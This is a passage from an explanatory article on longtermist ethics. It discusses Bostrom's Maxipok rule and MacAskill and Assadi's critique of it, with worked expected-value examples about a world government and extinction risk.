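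Bostrom described Maxipok as a kind of satisficing rule, one that aims for a good enough result instead of the best. It therefore ignores two differences that could matter a great deal. One is how bad a disaster is. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a permanent world of torture −100. A policy that leaves a 10 percent chance of extinction has an expected value of 90, and one that leaves a 9 percent chance of torture has an expected value of 82. Under Maxipok, the second policy is still better because it makes disaster less likely. The other difference, which critics have concentrated on, is how good an okay outcome is.

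### A world government that removes a small risk

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepted Bostrom's reasons for thinking humanity's long-term potential is enormously important. He objected that these reasons do not apply only to existential risk, because many other actions might also affect that potential.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, develops this criticism. They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with the value of a catastrophe set at zero. The subscript b stands for a baseline in which someone wastes their time or money, and x for the action. The gain from the action is

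(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

Their main example is a strong world government. Terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1 percent chance that this will happen within the century. A world government would remove the risk, but it would permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase control over citizens, lowering the value of the future by 5 percent. If the future without the government is worth 100, then:

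| | Without the government | With the government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding extinction | 99% | 100% |
| Value of the future if humanity survives | 100 | 95 |
| Expected value | 99 | 95 |

The existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Creating the government therefore causes a net loss of 4 points. It is still the right choice under maxipok, because a 5 percent loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

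The government would be worth creating if the extinction risk were above 5 percent. At a 1 percent risk, it could still be worth creating if its powers were likely to expire. If we ignore the harm it did while it lasted, it would do more good than harm as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below 20 percent, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. MacAskill and Assadi recommend a similar expiry for major treaties, which would lapse unless countries approved them again.

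If the government instead lowers the value of the future by 60 percent, what Maxipok implies depends on the threshold in Greaves's definition. With a threshold of 50 percent, the loss is an existential catastrophe, so under Maxipok we should reject the government. With a threshold of 90 percent, it is not a catastrophe, so we should give up 60 percent of the future's value to remove a 1 percent risk. A choice this important should not depend on which threshold people adopt.

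### Whether futures fall into two groups

MacAskill and Assadi argue that Maxipok would be justified if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, and no action could produce anything in between. Under this assumption, which they call Dichotomy, a permanent 5 percent loss would hardly ever happen, and preventing catastrophe would be almost the only way to improve the future. Bostrom had accepted part of this in a 2013 reply to Beckstead. He said the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously.

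In the same reply, Bostrom suggested one argument for Dichotomy, which is that any sufficiently good civilization will keep improving until it approaches the best possible one. If so, a civilization that had achieved 1 percent of what was possible might be almost certain to reach 90 percent. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing moral arguments that could change his mind.

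Another argument is that value has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach. Few people would give up a world without war, in which 100 billion people live free and very happy lives, for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. But it seems much less plausible that badness has a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If only goodness is limited, bad futures can still vary enormously. MacAskill and Assadi add that humanity might reach about 10²² star systems, so even a tiny chance that someone would fill them with suffering could make human survival bad in expectation. That would be a reason to promote extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

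The third argument is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. A future that missed it would then be nearly worthless by comparison. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness grow much more slowly than the light that causes them, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

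They think Dichotomy fails even if the third argument is right, because different groups may control different parts of space. If one group with 30 percent of the resources used them perfectly and the rest achieved nothing, the future would have 30 percent of the possible value. Giving that group another 1 percent of the resources would improve the future without preventing a catastrophe.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader replied that if thousands of groups divided space, good and bad territories would average out and every future would have about the same total value. That is true only if nobody can change each territory's chance of going well. With 10,000 independent territories, each with a 30 percent chance, the share that went well would almost always be between 28 and 32 percent. But if better institutions raised each territory's chance to 31 percent, the average share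 would rise too.

Maxipok might also hold if everything short of existential catastrophe eventually stopped mattering. But MacAskill and Assadi think people are at least as likely to make some values or institutions effectively permanent this century as they are to go extinct. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of themselves and checking that their goals had not changed. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack, so their first owners could keep them. Nobody has tested either idea over even a century, but a modest chance of such lasting effects is enough to count against Maxipok. In the world government example, someone who was 80 percent sure that the 5 percent loss would fade would still have no reason to prefer the government.

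### Rule of thumb or strict rule

Another reader in that discussion objected that MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger claim than the rule of thumb Bostrom proposed. They restate Maxipok as a general claim that, in the most important decisions, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. The reader thought people should judge a rule of thumb by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules they might realistically follow, and that one case in which it leads to a bad decision does not settle this.

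This is a fair defence of the 2002 text, but a less convincing one of everything Bostrom wrote, since in 2003 he said utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". MacAskill and Assadi also say that they are making the rule more precise.

The reader also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most changes that could permanently spoil the future would leave it less than 10 percent as good. Those changes would be existential catastrophes, so people following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. A permanent tyranny may do that much damage, but a slightly unfair division of space would probably do much less. How often following Maxipok is a mistake depends on how common such moderate losses are, and neither side has an estimate.

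A simple rule can also help people cooperate. A third participant pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape its future. This is a good reason to cooperate against extinction, but it supports Maxipok as a whole less well, because the rule also covers shrieks, and governments would have to agree about values to identify them.

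*Beyond Maxipok* keeps the rule but adds a second aim, "good reflective governance", an idea that *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. *Beyond Maxipok* starts from the view that futures do fall roughly into groups, because a great future requires many correct decisions. If there were 20 such decisions, each with an even chance of being made correctly by luck, people would get all 20 right about once in a million times. A great future would therefore need institutions that make good decisions reliably and pass that ability on.

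*Beyond Maxipok* advises against trying to set up those institutions within the next couple of decades, because nobody yet knows what they would need. Founders who acted too early might leave out something essential and create a system that carefully pursued the wrong goals and that nobody could later replace. In the meantime, the paper recommends encouraging honesty, cooperation and the search for truth.
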